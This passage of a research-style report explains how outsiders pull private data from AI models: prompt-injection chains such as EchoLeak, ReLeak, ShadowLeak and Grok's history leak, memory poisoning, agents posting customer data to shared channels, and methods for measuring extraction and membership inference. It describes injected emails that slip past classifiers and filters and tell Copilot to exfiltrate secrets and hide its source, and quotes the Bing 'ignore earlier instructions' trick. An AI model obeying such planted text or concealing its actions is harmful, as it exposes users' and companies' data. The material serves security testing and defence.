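Software that copies a file's text into the context also loses the file's permissions. A file store checks every request against a list of who may open the file, but the software copies only the text. The model receives Ms Hall's address without anything that ties it to her account. A rule in the system prompt about who may see the address is only more text for the model to take into account, so a reliable check has to happen before the text enters the context or after the output leaves the model.

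### Direct attacks and planted text

In a direct attack, the outsider types messages to the model and reads the answers. Because the answers go straight to the attacker, the difficulty is getting private data into the attacker's own conversation. If a shop's software fetches only the logged-in customer's orders, no wording of a message will bring another customer's address into that conversation.

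In a prompt injection attack, the outsider plants text in an email, web page or shared document that the victim's assistant reads. The assistant works with the victim's permissions, so its context may contain the victim's mail and files. But its answer goes to the victim, so the planted text must also make the assistant send the data to the outsider, usually through a web request. When a program requests a page or an image, it sends the address to the server, and the server's owner can read everything in that address. If the model writes a password into the address of an image on the outsider's server, loading the image sends the password to the outsider.

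SearchLeak, a vulnerability that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, falls between the two. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the victim only had to click a link to a genuine microsoft.com address. The link carried the attacker's text into the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Copilot then acted on that text with the victim's permissions. Varonis combined this with a flaw in the code that cleans up Copilot's answers and with a Bing service that would fetch an outside address. The attack could expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Microsoft has fixed the vulnerability.

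### The operator's instructions

The system prompt is the easiest target because the software puts it into every user's context. Anyone with access to the chat can attack it directly, and if the attack works, the model's answer contains the prompt.

In February 2023, a Stanford student told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its earlier instructions, and the chatbot revealed its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. A second student confirmed the result by posing as an OpenAI developer. The confirmation was important because a model asked for its instructions can invent plausible ones. An outsider can't compare the output with the original, but if different methods produce the same text, the model probably didn't invent it.

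Those two successes are not enough to estimate a success rate. A rate measured on one chatbot would also be a poor estimate for another, because it depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and what counts as success. Some testers might require the exact text, and others might accept a paraphrase of one rule.

Many system prompts contain nothing sensitive but can still help an attacker obtain sensitive data. An attacker who reads a prompt describing the model's tools learns which accounts the model can reach and what requests it can make. Microsoft's testers used this approach, discovering a system's internal function names before extracting user data.

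### Documents from a private store

The data an outsider can obtain from a document store depends on who may use the assistant connected to it. If a company connects a public chatbot to a store that includes internal files, an outsider can obtain private data in the chatbot's answers by asking about likely subjects and requesting the relevant passages in full.

Many companies let only their employees use such an assistant, so an outsider has to plant text and get the search to find it. A typical search looks for passages close in meaning to the user's question, so an email about parking is likely to turn up only when someone asks about parking. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a way around this. The attacker covers many subjects, either in many emails or in one long one, and puts the same hidden instructions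 under each subject. When Ravia's team at Aim Security tried the long email on Copilot, Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often.

### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak is the best-documented attack on an assistant's private documents. Copilot works inside programs such as Outlook and Teams. To answer a question, it searches the user's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat messages. The attacker in EchoLeak has no account at the victim's company and can only send email. The victim has Copilot and uses it for ordinary work. The attack ran as follows:

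1. The attacker sent an email that looked like normal business correspondence. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to stop injected instructions from reaching the model. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. The victim later asked Copilot a work question. Copilot's search found the email and placed it in the context beside internal documents.
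3. The email's instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive item in the context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. The attacker didn't need to know what the victim's files contained.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed one alternative way of writing them. A link would still have needed a click. The attacker therefore had Copilot write the address as that of an image, which a browser loads automatically.
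5. Copilot's web page allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites. One approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.
6. The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. The victim saw at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had defences at three of these points. The classifier checked the wording of the email, the filter checked the format of the link, and the browser's rule checked the name of the site. None checked whether an email from a stranger should be able to direct what Copilot did with the company's documents. Ravia's team called this kind of failure an "LLM scope violation" and considered it the core of the attack, because an attacker can find other wordings, formats and sites.

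Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the whole conversation, the documents it had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. Ravia writes that a company's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the leak.

Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still required the victim to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the context. This requirement is much easier to meet than that of earlier attacks, where the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious page or file.

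Aim Labs built a working version of the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both published details in June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production system. However, Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customer. The demonstration shows that the whole chain worked against a commercial product with several defences running, but not how likely a given email was to succeed.

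The official severity scores don't resolve the question either, because they conflict. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). For SearchLeak, Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports a lower score from Microsoft (6.5), which counted the victim's click as a mitigating factor, than from the database (7.5), which scored the attack as needing no action by the user.

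### Three more routes out of Copilot in 2026

The same team, now called Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security, returned to Copilot a year later. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published three new zero-click attacks on 3 December 2026. Each began like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. They differed in how the data left. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives these details:

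| Route | How the data left | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Copilot ran a program that sent the data straight to an outside server | 17 September |
| Saved files | Copilot saved an Office or PDF file containing a link with the data in it; the data left when Microsoft's background processing opened the file | 11 November |
| Images | Copilot put the data into an image address, which Microsoft's Bing service then fetched | 15 November |

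Microsoft confirmed the flaws by repairing them. No one has confirmed a data theft, and Cato says it knows of none. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the image route stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it.

The new attacks suggest that Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did not remove the underlying weakness. An outsider's email could still enter the context and direct the model, and Microsoft's defences against injected instructions stopped none of the three attacks. Copilot's ability to save files and run code had also created more ways for data to leak. The image route resembles EchoLeak and SearchLeak, because in each case a trusted Microsoft service contacted the attacker's server on Copilot's behalf. The code route instead got past the network block on Copilot's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs programs. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI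 Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented this block.

The saved-file route would be especially hard to notice because the data left later, when no one was using Copilot. A company that monitored only the conversation would have seen an assistant saving a document.

### Long-term memory

An outsider may want to read the notes that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations, or to add to them.

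Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated the second kind of attack on Google's Gemini in February 2025. Instructions hidden in a document made the assistant save false information in its memory after the user's next action. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's involvement and Gemini notifies users when its memory changes. Rehberger stole nothing from the memory, but an attacker can use a note planted there to steal data later. Such a note can affect any later conversation, even if the victim has deleted the document it came from, whereas an injected email affects only the conversations in which the assistant retrieves it.

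Varonis combined malicious links with persistent changes to Copilot's memory to get past its safeguards and leak sensitive data, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* (August 2026). Varonis named the attack CoSnitch, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its servers.

Outsiders can also obtain stored conversations. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack that obtained users' full chat histories from xAI's assistant Grok. The attacker put instructions on a web page and disguised them so that filters would not recognise them. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok followed the instructions and sent the user's data to an address the attacker controlled. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking data in August,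 although xAI had learned of the flaw in June.

Adversa AI also calls this a zero-click attack, but it required more from the user than EchoLeak did. The Grok user had to bring the malicious page to the assistant, while the Copilot user only needed a mailbox that accepts outside email. The attacks on Gemini, Copilot and Grok were all demonstrations by researchers. They show that attackers can alter memory and steal stored chats, but they don't provide success rates that a tester could use to compare products.

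### Accounts reached through tools

An outsider who controls an agent's behaviour can obtain data that wasn't in the context when the attack began, by having the agent fetch it with its tools. The agent can also use its tools to send the data out, so the attack doesn't need a browser to load an image.

ShadowLeak was an attack of this kind on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers information and writes reports. The victim had connected the agent to a Gmail account and allowed it to browse the web. The attacker sent an email with instructions, invisible to a human reader, to look for sensitive data in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers who found the flaw succeeded in all of their repeated tests.

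That is the highest measured rate among these cases, but the researchers wrote the email, controlled the inbox and repeated an attack they had already refined. Once the agent read the email, it followed the instructions dependably. The rate doesn't include the chance that a real victim has connected the account and then asks for something that makes the agent read the email. An attacker with a list of a company's addresses can partly make up for this by sending the email to everyone on it.

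ShadowLeak was also harder to detect than EchoLeak. In EchoLeak, the victim's browser started the request that carried the data out, so the company's monitoring might have recorded it. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research made the request from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's security software might have no record of it.

### Leaks during harmless requests

Agents can also reveal private data when nobody is trying to steal it. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, looked for cases where an agent responds to a user's harmless request by combining several services in a way that causes harm.

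In one example, a user asks an agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a closing summary to the billing team. The agent looks up the charges and refunds, the customer's orders and contact details, and the internal support ticket. It posts a summary containing all of this to a Slack channel that the company shares with an outside debt-collection firm. The firm now has the customer's address, purchases, payment information and the contents of the ticket, without having asked for any of it. This is a disclosure under OWASP's definition, but it isn't a privacy attack under NIST's because there was no attacker.

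A tester who examined each tool separately would probably miss this leak, because looking up a refund and posting to the billing channel are both part of the agent's job. The harm depends on what the agent has collected by the time it posts and on who can read the channel.

Hundreds of tools can be combined in far too many ways to try them all. Jung and colleagues had a language model describe each tool by what it needs before it can run, what it changes or reveals, and what harm it might cause. They connected one tool to another if the first could supply something the second needs. For example, creating a document supplies what a file-sharing tool needs. The resulting network had 914 tools from 30 simulated services and 29,367 connections.

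One program searches for possible leaks by starting from a tool that could expose data and moving backwards at random through the connections between tools, which produces a chain ending in the harmful step. A language model then writes a situation and a harmless user request that could lead an agent along the chain. If the agent causes harm, the program tries variations with other tools. If the agent gets stuck, the program works out what was missing and adds earlier steps to supply it. One chain failed at first because a database search lacked the right login. In the repaired version, the agent posted a company's treasury holdings to a channel with 214 members.

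The researchers tested four agents on 250 scenarios each. Two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the results. A scenario counted as harmful only if both agreed that real harm had occurred and that every request from the user was harmless.

| Model tested | Harmful, according to both judges | Harmful, according to at least one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 28.4% |
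| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 60.8% |

These percentages cover ten kinds of harm, including financial loss, deleted data and physical danger as well as the exposure of sensitive information, so they are not leak rates. They also depend on the judge, as the gap between the columns shows. For Claude Opus 4.8, accepting either judge's opinion nearly quadruples the figure.

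They also don't estimate how often an ordinary request goes wrong. The program designed the scenarios to end in harm and kept sending follow-up requests, adapted to the agent's replies, until harm occurred or it reached a limit. Both judges found evidence of harm in the opening exchange in only 1.1 per cent of scenarios. They judged this after seeing the whole run, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the follow-ups, but it suggests that most of the failures needed more than a single request.

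The claim that such leaks need no attacker is true of the billing case but perhaps not of all 192 harmful scenarios. For each scenario, Jung and colleagues' program chose one of twelve causes of harm, including prompt injection and poisoned memory. A user can make a harmless request while a document in the simulated world contains an attacker's instructions, so the study mixes accidents with attacks.

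The comparison between models also needs care. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it also wrote the scenarios and simulated the services. GPT-5.6 Sol helped judge its own results. DeepSeek's interface accepted only 256 tools at a time, while the other agents had all 914. Each model went through the test once.

The billing case is still relevant to attacks by outsiders. An outsider who knows that a company's agent posts summaries to a shared channel can join the channel for a legitimate reason and wait for private data to appear. The outsider's text never enters the agent's context, so a filter that looks for injected instructions won't detect the attack.

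### Newer and more sensitive data, but easier to contain

Data in the context can be only minutes old. Expert Insights reports that SearchLeak could expose a victim's login codes. These codes usually expire within minutes, so they would be useless by the time they appeared in training data, but an attacker who fetches a new one from the victim's inbox can still use it to get into an account.

This data also tends to be more sensitive than training data. Much of a model's training text comes from published web pages, while a company's assistant searches unpublished contracts, complaints and private messages for those relevant to the user's question. EchoLeak's instructions then had the model choose the most sensitive of them. Unlike in an attack on memorised text, the attacker doesn't need to generate millions of passages and guess which ones are real, although the model can still copy a detail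 wrongly.

However, the people who run the system can do more about a leak from the context than about a leak of memorised data. One successful injection exposes what one victim's assistant can reach, while a memorised record is in every copy of the model. A company can use access control to keep a file out of the context, and it can disconnect a document store, delete a planted memory or withdraw an agent's access to an account, all without retraining the model. Microsoft closed EchoLeak and all three ReLeak routes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A developer can't do this for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

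A leak can be contained only if someone notices it and acts. ShadowLeak might have left victims with no record on any company computer that data had been taken. Grok kept leaking data for weeks after its developer learned of the flaw.

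## How do testers measure leakage and prove that it is real?

One leaked address shows that a leak is possible, but not how often an attacker would succeed. To measure the success rate, testers need a fixed attack, a known number of tries and a record to compare the output with. They can plant the record themselves when testing for leaks from a model's context, but they often need other measures for memorised data.

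### A test from start to finish

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether one customer can get another's address from its chatbot. The testers first choose the data to protect, here the addresses in the order records. They copy the system and add 200 invented customers to the copy, each with a made-up address that appears nowhere else. Each address is a canary, a unique string planted in data so that its later appearance proves a leak.

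Next they set the attacker's access and budget. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists grey-box tests, in which the testers know part of how the system works, alongside black-box and white-box tests. The shop's testers choose a black-box test with an ordinary customer account and allow 20 conversations for each invented customer. The guide also advises testers to define success clearly and set a number of tries, because an attack that fails once may work later.

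The testers then run the attacks. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends sending them through the system's own interface, not directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters that protect real users. It also recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, since a system that resists one message may still leak data over many turns.

OWASP would also have the testers bypass the chatbot and query the search index directly with different customers' credentials. If the index returns another customer's order, the system fails the test, even if the chatbot leaves that order out of its answer. A test that used only the chat window could miss this flaw because the model's refusals would hide it.

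Finally, the testers compare every answer with the list of invented addresses, allowing for changes such as "fourteen" for "14". If they find three of the 200 addresses, the leak rate is 1.5 per cent of customers for an attacker who has 20 conversations per customer. With so few successes the estimate is rough, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 4.3 per cent. The testers should count customers, not conversations, because 20 conversations about the same customer are not independent.

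If the testers obtained no addresses, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, because a test of 200 customers has about a 5 per cent chance of missing leakage at that rate. This calculation covers only the attacks they tried. The Japanese guide warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in the exercise failed, since red teams have limited time and resources. OWASP asks testers to report which threats they did not test, and to give success rates instead of a single pass or fail.

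### Discoverable extraction

The shop's test covers only leakage from the context. To measure memorisation, testers usually run the standard test, in which they give the model 50 tokens from a passage of known training data and check whether it outputs the exact next 50. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. The extraction rate is the share of passages for which the model succeeds.

Most researchers use greedy decoding for this test, where the model always outputs the most probable token. Each passage then needs only one query, and repeating the query gives the same result. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that greedy decoding can miss a passage that is easy to extract.

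In one example, the model Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 of 50 tokens. The correct next token was only its second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. When the model instead chose at random among its 40 most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing the whole passage on each try.

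### Counting repeated tries

Hayes and colleagues therefore propose probabilistic extraction, which measures how many tries an attacker needs. If a model produces a text with probability q on each try, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − q) to the power n. To have at least a probability p of getting the text once, the attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If q is 0.01, an attacker needs 230 tries for a 90 per cent chance of success. For the Pythia passage, with q at 0.162, 14 tries are enough. In either case, greedy decoding might never produce the text, no matter how many times the tester runs it.

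The formula also shows that a test that finds no leak proves little. A text with a 0.01 probability of appearing on each try has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 300 tries. An attacker would probably extract the same text within 230 tries, so 300 failures can't safely rule out a leak.

A tester who can see token probabilities doesn't need to run all these tries. With a single query, the tester can calculate q by multiplying the model's probabilities for the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in blanks, using the probability of each token at the step when the model fills it in.

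On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the models' training data, the two measures gave very different results:

| Model | Rate with greedy decoding | Highest rate with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The rate has a ceiling because the model chose only among its 40 most probable tokens. If an email contains a token outside those 40, no number of tries will reproduce it.

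Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from an attacker with few tries. For Pythia 2.8B, an attacker sampling repeatedly would need more than 17 tries per email before the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of appearing reached the greedy rate. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more under repeated sampling at every number of tries.

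Hayes and colleagues don't prescribe values for n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the data. A stock phrase that leaks after a few tries may not matter, but even a small chance of leaking a credit card number may be too much, since the attacker can test each candidate and discard the wrong ones.

Both versions of the test assume that the attacker has the exact words that precede the secret, so they would miss a phone number that the model reveals only in response to a different prompt. They also understate memorisation in commercial chatbots, which usually reply to a user's text instead of continuing it.

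### Canary exposure

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how a developer can measure memorisation by planting canaries in the training data. The developer picks a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills it with random digits and adds the sentence to the training data. After training the model as usual, the developer compares the probability the model gives the planted sentence with the probabilities it gives the same sentence with other digits. The canary's rank is its position when these sentences are listed from most to least probable.

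exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Nine digits allow a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is about 30, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 30 bits. One that ranks thousandth has about 20, and one in the middle of the list has 1. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list needs.

Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave this one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable digit at each step, would still have missed it, because the model's most probable first digit was 0.

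Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computing, so testers can score a random sample and estimate the canary's rank from that. If the canary scores better than every candidate in the sample, they can fit a curve to the scores and extrapolate.

Google applied the method to Smart Compose, which suggests words as people write emails and uses a model trained on millions of users' messages. The testers planted canaries made of random words in the training data, each between one and 10,000 times. They found no measurable memorization of canaries planted only a few times. Even a canary planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10 bits, and the testers could not recover it with their extraction method. This result is reassuring about Smart Compose, but its model was far smaller than those behind today's chatbots and was trained on each canary less often than the models in most of the other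 experiments.

Exposure is especially useful for comparing ways of training a model. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues used different settings to train two models to almost the same accuracy. One memorised a canary so strongly that they could extract it after nine insertions, while the other memorised it much less. A developer who measured only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the safer settings.

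*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses planted codes, called canaries, to test fine-tuning. The researchers check whether the model's answers contain a planted code and compare the code's probability with that of other possible codes. The comparison can detect a slight increase in the code's probability even when no answer contains it. The resulting score, called exposure, is hard to compare between tests because its maximum depends on the number of candidate codes. A score of ten bits is the maximum with 1,024 candidates but modest with a billion, where the maximum is about 30.

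A canary can have high exposure without leaking. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a canary made of random words reached an exposure of 60 bits, which was still too low to extract it. Canaries may also be poor stand-ins for real secrets. A real phone number may appear beside its owner's name on several web pages, each worded differently, while a canary is usually one sentence repeated word for word. Outsiders can rarely plant canaries before training, except indirectly, such as by putting them in prompts to a provider that trains on its users' conversations.

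### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has the text and tries to learn whether it was in the training set. The Japanese guide gives the example of a bank that trains a model on customers' transactions. A successful attack could identify people who have taken out loans.

The simplest attacks score a text by the probability the model gives it, and treat texts that score above some threshold as members of the training set. To test an attack, researchers run it on known members and non-members and usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

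An attack with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an attack flags half of members and 1 per cent of non-members. If 100 of the attacker's 100,000 candidate texts are members, the attack flags 50 members and 999 non-members, so fewer than one in 20 flagged texts were in the training set.

LiRA, one of the strongest membership inference attacks, compares the target model with many reference models trained on different subsets of similar data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's precision, the share of flagged records that really were in the training data, fell from near-perfect to much lower levels when the researchers assumed a realistic proportion of such records and attacked models that had not overfitted. LiRA's scores were still useful for ranking records by risk.

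### Why many reported successes were misleading

Researchers often don't know exactly what a model was trained on, so many have used a text's date to infer whether it was in the training data. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. But a program can separate old articles from new ones without access to the model, for example by looking for mentions of recent events. An attack that scores well may therefore have detected only the date of the text.

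*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such "blind" methods can do far better than published attacks on the same test sets. It therefore uses models whose developers have published both the training data and copies of the model saved partway through training. Text the model trained on before a copy was saved serves as members, and text it trained on afterwards serves as non-members. Both come from the same collection, so a difference in dates no longer reveals which texts are members.

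*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the texts more closely. The researchers used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and chose members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. They also removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. As a check, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by word counts alone, and it did no better than guessing.

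They then tested 18 attacks. The best scored 0.68. Of those that needed no labelled examples, the best was one of the oldest and simplest, the comparison with a compression program that researchers had already used on GPT-2.

When Shi and colleagues swapped the matched members for randomly chosen ones, the scores of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, with some rising and others falling. On mathematical web pages, an attack based only on the text's probability gained 0.29, while the compression attack lost 0.31. A badly matched test can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

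The averages also hide large differences between kinds of data. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.88 on a set of school maths problems but only 0.57 on mathematical web pages. The number of copies in the training data didn't explain the difference. A developer who reported one average for the whole training set would miss that some of the data was much easier to identify.

### Stronger attacks

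Some researchers suspected that the results were weak because the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models and running LiRA with 128 of them at a time. An outsider is unlikely to do this against a large commercial model, so the results suggest an upper limit for attacks that use less compute.

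Attackers who have the model's weights can try other methods. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train the model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the texts in question. They expect it to learn to reconstruct its old training data more easily than other text. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) examine the model's attention, the values that determine how much each token influences the processing of others.

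| Attack | Texts compared | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Zaree and colleagues, on Llama 2 13B | Wikipedia text separated by date (WikiMIA) | 0.996 |
| Yin and colleagues, on Qwen2 7B | Versions of Wikipedia articles, chosen to reduce differences due to date | 0.606 |
| Shi and colleagues, best of 18 attacks on OLMo 2 | Matched texts from nine kinds of training data | 0.68 |
| Hayes and colleagues, LiRA on models with up to 1 billion weights | Random halves of the same web collection | 0.547 to 0.699 |

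The near-perfect score comes from the test set with the date problem, so it doesn't measure how well the attack would do on matched texts. Yin and colleagues' attack improved on earlier methods, most of which did worse than guessing on the same articles. They also report an AUC of 0.924 on scientific papers, but the non-members were later papers, so the date could have helped the attack again.

The LiRA results in the table are for models trained on each text once. Membership became easier to detect when models were trained on the same texts repeatedly. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Developers who fine-tune a model on a small private dataset often make several passes, so pre-training results may understate the risk to that data.

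Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were easy to extract. Of these, 713 were in the training data. They computed how likely the model was to produce the next 50 tokens of each text when given the first 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 tries for a 90 per cent chance of success. A membership test would thus have flagged texts that an outsider could hardly recover, so it is a poor substitute for an extraction test.

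### Proving extraction without the training set

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so anyone who claims to have extracted a text must also show that the text was in that data. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the output is enough evidence if it is so long and so close to the original that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation. This is why near-verbatim recall has a 100-word minimum and why Nasr and colleagues required 50 matching tokens.

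A long verbatim match is convincing evidence of leakage only if the text is hard to predict. A model that had never seen a passage but gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would produce 50 correct tokens in a row about once in a quadrillion tries. If it gave each correct token a probability of 0.95, as it might for an alphabetical list of countries, it would succeed about 8 per cent of the time.

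To estimate how often a model produces a text by chance, testers can repeat the attack on text that was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues did this in their study of repeated tries, using 10,000 spam emails that Pythia was not trained on. With 500,000 tries per email, 0.3 per cent of the spam emails had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron emails. This is good evidence that most of the Enron matches came from memorisation. But spam and office email are different kinds of writing, so the comparison has a milder form of the problem that affected WikiMIA.

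A harder objection is that a model can complete a text it never saw as a whole. It may have seen quotations from the text, an earlier draft, or hundreds of documents built on the same template. Shi and colleagues show how common such overlap is. They counted a text as outside the training data only if fewer than 20 per cent of its 13-token sequences occurred anywhere in that data. For scientific papers from one large archive, and for a collection of mathematical proofs and code, no candidate text met this standard. A model trained on such data might reproduce long stretches of a document that its developer left out of the training set.

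The output can therefore show that the model memorised certain words without showing which document they came from. For this reason, Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the passages they extracted were in the training data, not that the whole book was, unless they recovered almost all of it. The distinction may matter a great deal in a copyright case or when a developer needs to find and delete the source. It matters less to someone whose address the model has revealed, because the address is exposed whether the model learned it from one page or pieced it together from several.

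Phone numbers and addresses are too short to meet a 50-token standard. A tester who knows someone's phone number and can see token probabilities could instead rank it by probability among random numbers of the same format, as in a canary test. A high rank is evidence of memorisation only if the alternatives are equally plausible. If the real number has a local area code and the alternatives don't, the model may give it a higher probability for that reason alone. Repeating the test with other people's names would help, because a memorised number should rank much higher beside its owner's name than beside a stranger's.

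### Automated testing

Human testers can write only a limited number of attacks, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion weights answered them, and a classifier flagged the harmful answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7 per cent.

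The method also found replies that contained memorised training data, and others in which the chatbot gave out real phone numbers as its own contact details. For some leaks, the classifier can be simple, such as a few lines of code that look for text in the format of a social security number.

Attacks that succeed more often can be less varied. When Perez and colleagues rewarded the questioning model for provoking offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of its questions then contained the word "invisible". A red team that reported only the success rate would miss this loss of variety. The classifier can also flag harmless answers and overlook harmful ones, and lowering its threshold to catch more leaks produces more false alarms.

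Testers can use ready-made tools, including Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, both free and open source. However, OWASP's review of ten such tools listed none as testing for data disclosure. It listed garak and PyRIT as covering direct prompt injection and inputs designed to mislead a model, but not leaks of training data or membership inference. The ratings date from September 2024, so testers should check what the current versions cover. A clean report proves little about leaks if none of the tool's built-in checks covers the data in question.

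Checks that testers write themselves can also report false leaks and miss real ones. OWASP recommends pairing each attack with an automatic check. In its example, the attack asks for John's phone number and the check looks for any series of digits. This check would flag an invented number, an order number or a date, but would miss the real number if the model spelled it out in words. Searching for John's actual number in several formats would be more accurate.

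A tester who reads only an agent's final message could miss a leak, because the agent may send the data elsewhere. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker hides instructions in a support ticket as white text on a white background, telling the agent to find a database password and include it in its reply. The recommended check is whether the agent retrieves the password and one of its tools then sends data outside the company.

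### Extraction rates in developers' reports

Developers often publish extraction rates when they release a model. Hayes and colleagues cite the 2024 reports on Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3 as examples that used greedy decoding. These rates are useful for comparing models that a developer has tested on the same passages with the same settings, but they don't measure an outsider's chance of success. The Pythia results show that this chance could be several times higher with repeated tries, or lower with only a few.

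An average over ordinary training text is also a poor measure of how much personal data leaks, and Hayes and colleagues recommend measuring extraction rates for sensitive information separately. To judge the risk to people's phone numbers, a reader would need to know how many numbers the developer tested, how often each appeared in the training data, how many tries the testers made, and whether they attacked the finished chatbot or the model before chat training. Even a report with all these details would cover only leaks from the model's weights, so a company that connects the model to its customer records has to run its own test for leaks from the context.

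## How serious is the threat from outsiders in practice?

Measured extraction rates can overstate the threat because researchers often have advantages that a criminal would lack, such as the exact opening of the text they want and a copy of the right answer. The rates can also understate the threat, because many researchers try only one prompt on one model, while a criminal could keep trying. The threat also depends on whether outsiders have an easier way to get the same data.

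### The attacker's head start

The standard extraction test supplies 50 tokens of the original document, and Nazare and colleagues supplied 200 in their study of contact details. Their results with paraphrased passages showed that the exact wording matters a great deal. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) reports the same for the Pythia models. Masking or deleting a few random tokens inside the opening sharply reduced the extraction rate, while placing random characters in front of it reduced the rate less. An attacker who only partly remembers a document is therefore in a much weaker position than a tester who copies its opening from a file.

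Few outsiders have the exact opening of a secret text without also having the rest. A redacted court file is one exception, because it supplies the words around each missing name. A company's standard letter is another, because any recipient knows the text before the account number in other customers' letters, except for their names. Some attacks don't need any training text in the prompt. The repetitive task that made GPT-3.5 Turbo drift produced phone numbers and email addresses this way, but the attacker couldn't choose whose.

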